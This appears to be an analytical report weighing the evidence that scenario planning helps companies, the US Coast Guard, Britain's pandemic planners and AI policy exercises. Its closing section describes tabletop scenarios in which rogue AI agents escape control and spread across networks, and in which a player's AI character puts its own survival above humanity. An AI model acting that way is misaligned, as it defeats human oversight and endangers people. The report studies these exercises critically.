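Data from before a firm's first scenario exercise would help with some of these problems. Suppose that users' return on capital rose from 10 to 12 percent after they began scenario planning, while non-users' rose from 8 to 9.5 percent over the same years. A survey at the end would show users 2.5 points ahead, even though their return had risen only half a point more than non-users'.

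Research on strategic planning in general offers a rough benchmark. Brian Boyd's 1991 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies, found that companies that planned more had slightly better financial results on average. Boyd criticized most of the studies for sorting companies into planners and non-planners, or by how formal their planning was, without measuring its quality. He also criticized several for comparing planning with profits from the same period, because a strategic decision can take years to affect profits.

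Crude measures like these usually make a real association look weaker, so the true one may be stronger. But better measurement alone wouldn't show whether planning raises profits or whether profitable companies can afford more planners.

Scenario planning is only one part of strategic planning, so its correlation with profits is probably small as well. Researchers would need about 780 companies for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. With 70 companies, they would have the same chance only if the correlation were about 0.33.

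### Prepared companies, seven years later

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in 2008 and looked up their financial results in 2015, leaving time for any benefits of preparation to appear. They studied corporate foresight, which includes spotting changes in a company's surroundings, working out what they mean and trying out responses. They invited 467 companies and received usable answers from 83.

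They compared how much foresight each company practised with how much it needed. Suppose a manager at the imaginary port answers the questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. Her answers average 3.4 for spotting changes, 4.1 for interpreting them and 2.7 for trying out responses. The researchers would convert these averages to levels 3, 4 and 2 on a four-level scale and take the lowest, so the port's practice is at level 2. Its need for foresight depends on how complex and changeable its surroundings are. If her answers about complexity and change average 2.5 and 3.2, they become levels 2 and 3. Here the researchers take the higher level, so the port needs level 3 and is one level short.

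| Category | Foresight compared with need | Average profitability in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | Matches it | 16% |
| Neurotic | Exceeds it | About 10% |
| Vulnerable | One level short | About 10% |
| In danger | Two or more levels short | About 9% |

The port would count as vulnerable. If the manager's answers about trying out responses had averaged 3.0 instead of 2.7, it would have counted as vigilant.

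Rohrbeck and Kum report that vigilant companies were 33 percent more profitable than average, earning 16 percent instead of 12. They also report that vigilant companies' market value grew 200 percent more, rising by 75 percent over the seven years, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample. A vigilant company worth €100 million in 2008 would therefore have ended up worth €175 million, which is 40 percent more than the €125 million it would have been worth at the whole sample's growth rate.

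To allow for differences between industries, the researchers also compared the most profitable fifth of companies in each industry with the least profitable fifth. Vigilant companies made up 63 percent of the top group and 24 percent of the bottom group. The researchers give no p-values for this comparison and treat any difference above 15 percent as significant, however few companies are involved. They describe ten vigilant companies in the top group, which implies a group of 16, and the figure for the bottom group fits 4 out of 17. With those numbers the p-value is about 0.04, but it would have been about 0.16 if two of the ten had not been vigilant.

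Even if the difference is real, the study can't show that scenarios caused it. The researchers mention scenario analysis as one way to interpret change, but they never ask whether a company uses it. They ask, among other things, whether employees share information freely and whether people often challenge basic assumptions. A company could score well without ever having written a scenario, and one that wrote scenarios every year could get the lowest score because it never tried anything out. The questions also nearly describe a well-managed company, so the study may have found only that well-managed companies perform better.

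The researchers checked whether successful companies had more foresight to begin with, and found that in 2008 the most profitable companies were on average less well prepared than the least profitable ones. This is good evidence against the simplest form of reverse causality, in which rich companies invest in foresight because they can afford it.

But it makes another of their results harder to interpret. Between 2008 and 2015, 40 percent of vigilant companies moved up a performance group within their industry, compared with 9 percent of the others. If vigilant companies tended to start lower, more of them had room to rise, and companies often recover from a bad year whatever they do. Recovery from bad luck would only return them to average, though, so it can't explain why vigilant companies were ahead by 2015.

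Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that companies doing well saw little need to prepare, and cite research in which companies that expected disappointing returns spent more on research and development. A company in trouble may have increased its foresight and its research budget at the same time, and perhaps also replaced its managers. Any of these changes could have caused its recovery. They recommend that future studies adjust for research spending and past performance.

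The definition of preparation creates a further problem, because a company in calm surroundings needs little foresight and can count as vigilant while doing very little. About 62 percent of the companies needed one of the two higher levels of foresight, but only 29 percent had reached those levels, so fewer than half of the high-need companies could have been vigilant. If calm surroundings also lead to steadier profits, vigilant companies would do better even if foresight were useless. A fairer test would compare companies that need the same level of foresight but practise different levels.

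The timing of the survey may have made this worse. Managers answered in autumn 2008, during the financial crash, and the questions about need included how strongly financial markets and the world economy affected their company. A company that the crash had badly damaged could score as underprepared and then do poorly for years because of the crash.

Some companies had also dropped out of the data by 2015, leaving profits for 70 of the 83 and changes in market value for 42. The vigilant group had about 30 members in 2008. If 25 of them earned the reported 16 percent and the missing five had lost 10 percent, the average for all 30 would be 11.7 percent, slightly below the sample's average of 12. This is an extreme case, and the companies missing from the other groups may have done badly too.

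The researchers also looked for signs of how foresight had helped. One vigilant car manufacturer had set up technology scouting teams and become a leader in features such as automated parking. An unprepared chemicals supplier got 40 percent of its revenue from one product and didn't foresee that cheap competition would turn that product into a commodity. These examples make the explanation more believable, but they couldn't have counted against the theory, because the researchers chose them from companies that had followed the predicted pattern. The researchers didn't describe any vigilant company that failed or any unprepared one that prospered.

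EDHEC, a French business school, quotes Rohrbeck as saying the study "clearly demonstrates" that companies benefit greatly from systematic preparation. But the paper lists variables that future studies should adjust for, which suggests more caution.

Australia's climate reporting rules could provide a fairer comparison. Companies just above a size threshold have to write climate scenarios before companies just below it do, and the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Researchers could compare their later investments and profits without worrying that only the best-run companies had chosen to use scenarios. But the comparison would measure the effect of compulsory scenarios, which many companies treat as a formality, so it could miss the benefits of a more serious exercise.

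### What an exercise costs and when it pays

A serious scenario exercise takes a lot of work. For the American transport workshops, Phadnis and colleagues held a symposium for a few dozen managers, led a brainstorming session, drafted 12 short scenarios, collected comments and surveyed people in the industry before they wrote the four final scenarios. They could reuse these in several workshops, but a company writing scenarios for a single decision can't spread the work that way.

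Ramirez and colleagues surveyed graduates of an executive course in scenario planning and analysed 128 of their projects. The median project lasted more than a month, and the median respondent spent 20 to 40 percent of their working time on their project while it was under way. Most respondents had led their projects, so these figures are weak evidence of how much time busy executives spent.

The paper concludes that scenario planning takes less time than people expect, but the survey asked how much time respondents had wanted to spend, not how much they had expected to spend. Sixty-two spent less than they wanted, 61 spent about as much, and only five spent more. Those who spent less may have been short of time rather than efficient.

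Ramirez and colleagues also conclude that experience reduces the time needed, but several of their own correlations suggest the opposite. Respondents who had taken part in more exercises spent a larger share of their time on the project (a correlation of 0.26), and so did those whose organizations did more scenario planning (0.22). Perhaps scenario work is a bigger part of an experienced planner's job. Based on these figures, a company has little reason to expect its second exercise to take less time than its first.

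The survey didn't collect costs in money, so suppose an exercise costs the imaginary port $500,000 in fees and staff time. In the earlier example with a 50 percent chance of growth, building the terminal in stages was worth $100 million more on average than building it all at once. The exercise would pay for itself if it made the board half a percentage point more likely to choose the better plan. For a $2 million warehouse, where the better choice might be worth $100,000, the same exercise would cost more than the port could gain from it.

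A benefit of half a percentage point is too small to detect by comparing companies. A trial would need about 157,000 decisions in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 50.5 percent in the share of good decisions. The lack of convincing evidence from profits is therefore a weak reason to think that scenario exercises waste money on large decisions. But an exercise that lowered the chance of making the better choice by half a point would be just as hard to detect, and it would cost the port $500,000 on top of the fees.

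To limit the cost, the port's directors could first spend an afternoon working out what they would do if their biggest shipping line left, much as the credit union considered a future in which it couldn't rely on Enron. If they had no good answer, they would have a reason to pay for the full exercise.

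## What scenario exercises have changed in government

Governments can't use profits to judge whether their scenario exercises worked. Officials in some long-running programmes say the exercises made them think further ahead, but policies that an exercise changed are much harder to find. In Britain, exercises in 2016 exposed serious gaps in pandemic plans, and officials had closed only some of them when Covid-19 arrived.

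### How public decisions differ from company ones

Suppose a national government owns the imaginary port. A private owner could judge the new terminal mainly by the return on its money. The government also cares about jobs, lorry traffic in nearby villages, the marsh the terminal would cover, and whether another region needs the money more. No single figure can combine these, so two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the terminal was a success.

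Several bodies would also share the decision. The transport ministry might pay for the terminal, while an environment agency issues the permit and the local council controls the access road. The European Environment Agency notes that public scenario teams can struggle to identify their client. It also cites a comparison of five regional exercises in which the daily work of developing scenarios hardly differed between the public and private sectors, so the difficulty seems to lie in who takes part and who acts on the results.

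Elections and reshuffles add to the problem. If a minister has a 40 percent chance of leaving the job each year, one who attended the workshop has about a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of still being there three years later. The successor receives the recommendations but didn't attend the workshop that was supposed to make them convincing.

Public bodies also use scenarios to help people who disagree about the future agree on what to do now. The council may expect trade to triple while the environment agency expects it to stay flat, and no forecast will settle the argument. But both might accept a single berth with land reserved for more, because that plan does tolerably well in either case. This is a benefit if it ends a deadlock, though people can also agree on a bad plan.

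The best-known attempt to build agreement took place at Mont Fleur in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, when 22 people from politics, business and universities wrote four scenarios for the country after apartheid. Cairns and Wright question the long-term benefits in *Making scenario interventions matter*, pointing to South Africa's decline in a corruption index and its rank of 105th out of 156 countries for happiness. As with Shell's rise in the oil rankings, too many other things affected these figures for them to show whether the exercise helped. Comparing what the participants said about economic policy before and after they met would be more informative.

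### Evaluations that looked for effects on policy

The European Environment Agency's review found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims often made for scenarios. One of the works it covers, a 2006 review by da Costa and colleagues, found that foresight exercises had limited relevance for practical policy decisions. Another, a study of four sets of global change scenarios, found that climate scenarios were mostly used for further modelling, although they could also help to frame public debate.

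Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 article on scenario planning in public policy. They found that governments mostly used scenarios early in the policy process, to draw attention to an issue or to frame it. There was much less evidence that officials used them when designing policies, choosing between options or putting policies into practice. The article is not independent of the agency's review, because Volkery managed the review and Ribeiro guided its publication.

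Early influence is hard to trace. A workshop on flooding might lead an official to raise the subject with colleagues, and a law might follow six years later, written by people who had never heard of the workshop. So evaluations probably miss some real effects. But evaluators can credit almost any exercise with "raising awareness", and those who do so without checking will almost never find a failure.

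Participants can also agree less than they think they do. The review describes a study in which van 't Klooster and van Asselt closely observed a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of the two axes that defined the scenarios. The project went ahead anyway and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. Similarly, two port directors could agree that "trade stays flat" while one means tonnage and the other means revenue. A facilitator can check whether a group agrees by asking members to write down, separately, what they have agreed to.

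Oteros-Rozas and colleagues (2015) revisited 23 local projects from 2003 to 2014 in which scenario teams worked with the people a decision would affect. According to Cairns and Wright, Oteros-Rozas's team found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two of them.

That could mean that the effects faded or that nobody looked for them. If half of the 23 projects had lasting effects but researchers had gone back to check only one project in five, they would have found lasting effects in about two. If they had checked all 23 thoroughly, finding two would mean that about 9 percent had lasting effects. Some of the later projects had also had little time to show any. The review gives no reason to assume that local projects have lasting effects, but we can't tell from it how many do.

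Cairns and Wright think that power explains many of the failures. Farmers and a village council may agree on a plan that a regional government or a large landowner then blocks, sometimes after supporting it in public. They propose that scenario teams work out beforehand how powerful outsiders will respond. This is sensible, but their method for doing it is conceptual, and they acknowledge that finding out whether the benefits last would require revisiting a broad sample of projects a decade or more later.

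### The US Coast Guard's repeated exercises

Many government programmes don't last long enough for anyone to do that. *Foresight in the Federal Government* summarizes interviews about 21 programmes and organizations, nearly all of them American federal bodies. The Environmental Protection Agency set up a futures unit in the early 1990s and lost it when a reorganization abolished the office it belonged to. The summary credits the unit with originating Energy Star, the label for efficient appliances. That would be a large effect on policy, but the summary gives no evidence for it. A futures group at the FBI lost its supporters in middle management as they changed jobs, and nobody had tried to tie its work to the Bureau's strategic plan.

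The Coast Guard is the main exception. In 1998 its new Commandant, Admiral James Loy, thought the service was good at reacting to emergencies but bad at planning. He set up a small office and hired consultants to run an exercise called Long View. In 2003 it became a regular programme called Evergreen.

Cherryflava's *How thinking long-term can improve how you manage in the short-term* reproduces a description of the Coast Guard's scenario exercise. The team chose four uncertainties: the role of the federal government, the strength of the economy, threats to American society, and demand for maritime services. Each could be high or low, which gave 16 possible worlds, and the team developed five of them into scenarios set 20 years ahead. Workshop participants then came up with ten strategies meant to serve the Coast Guard well in all five.

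Evergreen also deals with leadership turnover better than most public programmes. Each cycle takes four years and ends shortly before a new Commandant takes office, so the new leader has the results when writing a plan. Commandants come from within the service, and nearly all the candidates have taken part in an earlier cycle. When officials described the programme for *Foresight in the Federal Government*, it had two full-time staff and cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year.

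The strongest favorable evidence comes from Scoblic's doctoral dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020), which includes a qualitative study of the programme. Scoblic's *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* (2021) concludes that the exercises gave people a structure for thinking about the distant future, which led them to think about it more. When they returned to their ordinary jobs, they applied this longer view to daily problems. Even sceptics thought the exercises had some value. One former executive called the change an "inflection point". In *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with the blog Mechanical Dolphin, Scoblic says that participants found their whole way of thinking about time had changed.

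This is better evidence than a questionnaire on the last day of a workshop, because it covers a programme of more than 20 years and people who had returned to other work. But it relies largely on participants' own accounts and has no comparison group. Officers who volunteer for a prestigious exercise may already have been more interested in the future, and ambitious ones had a reason to praise a programme that admirals supported. Scoblic also co-founded a consultancy that sells this kind of work.

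The clearest example of a changed decision is the Coast Guard's reorganization. The service had two halves that rarely communicated, one for safety and environmental rules and one for operations such as rescues. In the interview *Future-Proofing Your Strategy with Scenario Planning* (Harvard Business Review, 2020), Scoblic says that the participants saw no future in which this division made sense. The service experimented with closer cooperation, but didn't rethink its whole structure until the attacks of September 2001 forced it to. Scoblic thinks the scenarios had prepared the service for this change and helped it adapt faster.

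That is plausible, but the attacks would have forced changes anyway. In 2003 the Coast Guard moved into the new Department of Homeland Security, and port security became a far bigger job. To show that the scenarios made a difference, a historian would need documents from before the attacks that set out the later structure and cite Long View as the reason for it.

One of the five scenarios, "Balkanized America", described terrorists striking the United States frequently. The scenario was valuable because it made officers think about such a world, but it isn't evidence that they could foresee the actual attacks. Threats to American society were high in eight of the 16 possible worlds, so five worlds picked at random would have had about a 99 percent chance of including at least one dangerous world.

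Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) reports that the Coast Guard put more emphasis on preparing for Arctic missions in 2005, after its foresight work suggested that melting ice would open new sea routes. Climate scientists had been warning about the ice for years, so the service might have reached the same conclusion without scenarios.

### An unfavorable reading of the same programme

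James Valentine, a retired Coast Guard commander, argues in *The Coast Guard* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that the service still can't plan for its future. He quotes a 2020 RAND Corporation study, which found that the Coast Guard's planning generally had no obvious connection to structured foresight and that none of the documents that fed into its budget had a "robust connection" with Evergreen's work.

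Valentine also scored eight Coast Guard strategy documents for signs of strategic thinking, such as linking the past to the future or identifying the causes of a problem. Each document scored between 1 and 3 out of 15, while a Marine Corps planning document scored 15. Of the 298 tasks in the Coast Guard documents, 65 percent only redirected existing resources, compared with about 6 percent of the Marine Corps' 53 tasks.

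The difference in scores is weaker evidence than it appears. One person did the scoring, knowing which service had written each document, and chose the Marine Corps for comparison because it had recently transformed itself. Several of the Coast Guard documents cover a single subject, such as illegal fishing, and wouldn't be expected to include a vision for the whole service. But the Coast Guard's general strategic plan for 2018 to 2022 scored only 1, which is hard to excuse.

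In 2016 auditors at the Government Accountability Office reported that the Coast Guard could not tell whether its actions in the Arctic were working, even though foresight had supposedly changed its priorities there. By 2018 the service had a backlog of at least $2.6 billion in construction and maintenance on shore. Buildings wear out slowly and predictably, so an organization that had learned to think ahead should have foreseen the backlog. The Coast Guard may have foreseen it and lacked the money, but the auditors found that it also failed to tell Congress how much it needed.

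Even the Coast Guard's reorganization looks less impressive in practice. Beginning in 2003, the Coast Guard placed its field operations under unified local commands called Sectors, which were meant to start small and later receive their full staff and equipment. But one officer told Valentine that admirals had recently said the Sectors would stay as they were.

Valentine interviewed only six officers and doesn't explain how they were chosen, so they may have been unusually critical. This evidence also can't show that Evergreen had no effect, because the Coast Guard might have planned even worse without it. Scoblic mostly studied what people thought, while Valentine looked at documents, budgets and buildings. Their accounts are compatible because officers can think harder about the long term without having a way to influence next year's budget.

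Air Force staff similarly said that their foresight work produced goals so general that the service could fund 100 different items without necessarily getting closer to meeting those goals. Experts in the American transport-agency workshops moved towards more flexible ways of funding infrastructure, but the workshops did not show that any budget had changed.

Evergreen wouldn't have to change much to pay for itself. A four-year cycle costs $2 million to $3 million, or about 0.4 percent of the roughly $670 million price of one of the Coast Guard's large cutters, not counting the time of the roughly 200 people who take part. But nobody has shown that a cycle saved even that much. A historian could start with the ten strategies from 1998, checking how many were already under way, how many the service had funded ten years later, and whether the scenarios appear in the budget papers.

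The Coast Guard has since tried to connect foresight to budgets. RAND's *Paratus Futurum* describes a game for officers, set in Evergreen's scenarios, in which teams divide up resources that can never cover every contingency. The service announced new Evergreen reports, on subjects including Antarctica and the seabed, in Shapiro (2025), *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 193/26* (2026), a notice to its workforce, describes a new directorate that brings together the foresight office and the office that analyses programmes. These announcements come from organizations with a stake in the work. The directorate opened only in September 2025, so it is too early to look for effects on spending.

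### Britain's pandemic exercises

An exercise can fail to protect people for different reasons. Suppose a port's cranes all depend on one electrical substation beside the quay, and a storm floods it. If the port board's scenarios never included a flood, the scenarios were bad. If one of them did, and an engineer noticed the problem but the directors never took it in, the board didn't learn the lesson. If the directors agreed to move the substation but then spent the money on something else, they learned the lesson but didn't act on it. Better scenarios would help only with the first failure.

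Britain had examples of all of them before 2020. The main exercise, Cygnus, ran for three days in October 2016 and involved about 950 people from national and local government, the health service and elsewhere. It simulated a single scenario, so it was not strictly scenario planning, which uses a set of contrasting scenarios. The scenario began in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic, with up to half of the population likely to fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people likely to die.

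Influenza was a reasonable choice because it had caused most of the pandemics of the previous century, but the national strategy dealt with little else. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus also started near the peak, so it skipped the weeks in which a government might still contain a disease by testing people and tracing their contacts. A second scenario that started with the first ten cases would have raised questions about those weeks.

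Scenario exercises outside Britain have also tended to rehearse familiar dangers. A 1999 study for an American commission on national security, cited by the European Environment Agency, examined 20 sets of security scenarios and found that they mostly extended current worries.

British officials had already rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, in a smaller exercise called Alice. It dealt with MERS, which South Korea had struggled to control the year before. The participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient, and for a system to collect data about those contacts. Alice and Cygnus gave the government two contrasting scenarios in a single year. Officials could have compared them to see which preparations would help in both, such as protective equipment, and which would be vital in one, such as large-scale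 contact tracing. But the participants' understanding of the problem did not spread to the government as a whole, and the national strategy, written in 2011, remained a strategy for influenza.

The lessons of Cygnus reached ministers. The official report on the exercise, finished in 2017, said the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons, and the government set up a board to act on them. The Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 when Covid-19 struck.

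The board had stopped meeting for about a year from November 2018, because the government needed its staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. That work, which also relied on a worst-case scenario, displaced the board's planning. Some witnesses told the Inquiry that the Brexit work had also helped, for instance by building up stocks of medicine.

Ministers may have been right to put Brexit first because it had a set date, but stopping the other work altogether was probably a mistake. Suppose finishing it would have saved £20 billion in a severe pandemic, and the chance of such a pandemic in any year is 2 percent. A year's delay then costs £400 million on average, far more than the salaries of a few dozen officials. But in 49 years out of 50, nobody would have noticed the delay, so this kind of work is easy to postpone.

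A count of eight out of 22 is a poor measure of how much the missing lessons mattered. The finished work included a draft law for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. Work on social care was still unfinished. Cygnus had shown that care services would struggle if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to make room, and in the spring of 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month. Finishing the work might have protected some of the residents, but a shortage of tests also put them at risk, and a plan for influenza might not have dealt with that. Hallett concluded only that better preparation might have reduced the harm to people and the financial cost.

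The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wanted the government to publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six. Deadlines and publication should help most with lessons that ministers have accepted and then neglected, because journalists and opposition politicians can ask what happened to them. They won't broaden a scenario that is too narrow, and they may tempt officials to record only lessons that are easy to act on.

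The US Bureau of Prisons found on a smaller scale that agreeing to act isn't enough. It trained about 600 people in foresight and had small groups start projects after each session, but many projects met no clear need and participants often didn't finish them. The Bureau then switched to six projects a year, each with a six-month deadline and tied to something senior staff had said they wanted.

Britain held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. To test whether the government has become better at acting on such exercises, outsiders could choose the most important actions that follow from Pegasus, then check in 2028 which of them have the money, staff and equipment they need.

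## What to expect of scenario exercises for AI labs and policymakers

Scenario exercises about advanced AI have reached senior officials and AI company staff, and some of the people involved say their thinking changed. But no decision maker appears to have credited a particular decision to one of these exercises in a published account, and no study appears to have compared participants with similar people who did something else. For now, expectations must rest largely on the older research, some of which applies poorly to AI.

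### Whom the exercises have reached

Most scenario exercises about AI are tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of decision makers in an imagined crisis. The players usually work through only one future, whereas the port's board compared its options in four.

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published the best-known AI scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. It describes how AI could become superhuman by the end of 2027 and has two endings. According to the group's *AI 2027* round-up of reactions, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave a talk at OpenAI. Organizations can also use the group's *About Us* page to request a tabletop exercise.

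Vice President JD Vance read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025 an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Admirers of AI 2027 can call this a success, since a vice president treated a pause as conceivable, and critics a failure. Without a record of what Vance thought before he read the scenario, neither side can show that it made any difference.

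Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere have developed since 2018, has a longer record. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Only four were for AI companies. Twenty-nine were for students, training courses, academics or think tanks, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI.

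RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are aimed more directly at government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Players usually act as the President's senior national security advisers for two hours. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out to about 13 players per run. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

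Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to act immediately but describes its findings as preliminary. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting on AGI with two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The meeting covered warning signs and "no-regrets" actions but was not a scenario exercise. Lieu had already co-chaired a House task force on AI in 2024, so if he now sponsors a bill on the subject, the meeting may have had little to do with it.

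### What players say about themselves

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing a rogue AI in the AI 2027 exercise, with others playing the US President and his chief of staff. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists the beliefs Scott Alexander changed while helping to write the scenario. For example, he came to expect that people would fear AI's use in hacking before its use in biological weapons. Readers can compare a list like this with events, which makes it more useful than a general statement that an exercise was eye-opening. But someone who reads the scenario in an afternoon may have a different experience from Alexander's.

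A few enthusiastic accounts would be likely even if most players learned nothing. If one in twenty of RAND's first 700 players found the experience transformative, 35 people could give such an account.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also think the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. They say players arrive with some confidence in their views about AI progress and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that these are only facilitators' impressions. Three of the four authors designed the game and ran it, and facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. A separate study based on surveys and interviews was still forthcoming in 2024. Participants answer surveys before and after playing, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge centre where the game began. Publishing those answers would help,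 but without a comparison group researchers couldn't separate the effect of the game from the effect of talking about AI with experts for four hours.

In a pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 percent said they had become more concerned, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Some may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Either way, if three minutes can produce such answers, similar answers after a four-hour exercise are poor evidence that the exercise added anything.

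*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that notetakers record the issues players raise and the capabilities and plans they wish they had. RAND analysts then look for common themes. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but RAND's published method doesn't measure changes in belief or score the players' decisions. Girven writes that the exercises are revealing how "decision quality changes" as technology speeds up, but showing this would require a measure of decision quality.

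The results of these exercises are suggestions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on exercises in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company claims to have built it already. Players wanted, among other things, a credible way to check such claims. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, propose better monitoring for biological threats. A government may well have acted on some of this advice, but no official appears to have said publicly that they funded, delayed or cancelled something because of it.

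### Better judgments or only different ones

To expect these exercises to improve AI decisions, we would have to believe that they change players' judgments for the better, that the players have authority, that confident and successful leaders also change their judgments, and that their organizations follow through.

Scenario exercises plausibly change participants' judgments. In the American transport workshops, experts changed more than half of their judgments about investments, but there was no control group, so we don't know how many they would have changed anyway. Exercises about AI may change more judgments, because many people have never thought through what a much more capable system would do. This advantage may be shrinking, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players knew more about AI risk in later games than in earlier ones.

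It is harder to judge whether the change is an improvement. In the older experiments, scenarios led people to choose more robust fishing strategies but also to forecast phone demand less accurately. For AI, the most encouraging evidence comes from the game Intelligence Rising. When its designers wrote the rules around 2019, they deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they had expected. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates, so players who came away expecting faster progress had probably improved their forecasts.

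This was partly luck, because the designers hadn't meant the game's pace to be accurate. If AI had stalled in 2021, the exaggerated pace would have made the same players' forecasts worse. CSER also says that one of the game's purposes is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. A game that does this well will help people who underestimate the risks but mislead those who overestimate them.

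The facilitators' own beliefs also changed, and it is even less clear that these changes were improvements. They became much more worried that a race to build advanced AI could cause a war. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" such a race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, partly because players acting as the Chinese government tended to take AI safety seriously. But most of the players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Their choices are evidence of how people in Britain imagine the Chinese government, which may be quite different from how it behaves. The facilitators had also written the rules and decided how players' actions turned out, so the lessons they drew from the game could easily have been their own assumptions.

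Organizers could have tested players' forecasts with almost no extra work. RAND held the first runs of its Robot Insurgency exercise in spring 2025 and set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026. If players had estimated, before and after the session, the probability that AI agents would carry out a major cyberattack by March 2026, researchers could have scored the estimates within a year. They could have learned a good deal from ten such questions in each of 52 runs, though little from a single question.

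### When everyone works from one story

The transport experts shifted their judgments towards investments that suited the one scenario they had worked with. An AI exercise built on a single storyline risks skewing participants' judgments in the same way.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players have to advise the President without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide. Players wanted faster analysis of AI attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems. These would be useful if AI agents escaped. The exercise can't show how much a government should spend on them, because nobody compared them with what the government would need if AI progress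 slowed or a few companies became more powerful than their regulators.

The first half of the exercise comes closer to scenario planning. While the culprit was unknown, players considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and found that the best responses conflicted. They thought the United States might have to prepare for a fight over Taiwan if China was to blame, but would need China's help to lock down networks if an AI was. They then looked for actions that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Organizers who want advice that doesn't depend on one scenario could spend more of their two hours on this part.

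Suppose an official has to choose between two programmes that cost the same. An emergency system for shutting down rogue AI would be worth $500 million if AI agents escape within the next few years, and nothing if they don't. Hiring technical staff would be worth $150 million in either case. The emergency system is the better choice only if the chance of an escape is above 30 percent. The official starts at 20 percent, plays through a vivid scenario in which agents escape, and raises her estimate to 40 percent, so she switches from hiring staff to the emergency system. On average, the switch gains the government $50 million if the true chance is 40 percent and loses it $50 million if the true chance is 20 percent. She can't tell from the exercise which estimate is right, because its designers decided beforehand that the agents would escape.

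Games with different plots can still share one premise. In Intelligence Rising, some games end in a treaty and others in war, but every game is set in a world where AI can advance rapidly within 10 to 14 years. Players can learn a lot about how governments might behave in that world without learning how likely that world is.

Readers of AI 2027 may also remember the date better than the reasoning. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project explained how its forecasts had changed since the scenario came out, so an official who read only the original would be relying on a forecast the group had revised. Members of the group also support a particular policy. In July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. The proposal may be wise, but an agency that uses their exercise to choose a policy should probably use other groups' scenarios as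 well.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five contrasting scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A set like this makes it harder to plan for only one future, but it can mislead readers who give each scenario a 20 percent chance. AI has advanced so fast in the past year that an AI winter in the near future is probably much less likely than that.

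The AI 2027 exercise could be used to test whether chance events in a game change players' estimates of AI risk. According to Adler, a dice roll at the start determines the AI character's values. In his game the roll went badly, and his AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The roll isn't evidence of how real AI systems will behave, so players' estimates of AI risk should be the same, on average, after good and bad rolls. If they differ, players are drawing conclusions about real AI from a chance event. Researchers would only have to ask each player for an estimate at the end of the game. They would need about 17 games with each kind of roll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, assuming 12 players per game whose answers correlate at 0.2.

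### Authority, confidence and follow-through

Smith and colleagues give unusually clear figures on who took part in the four Robot Insurgency runs. "Principals" are the most senior officials, such as deputy secretaries.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
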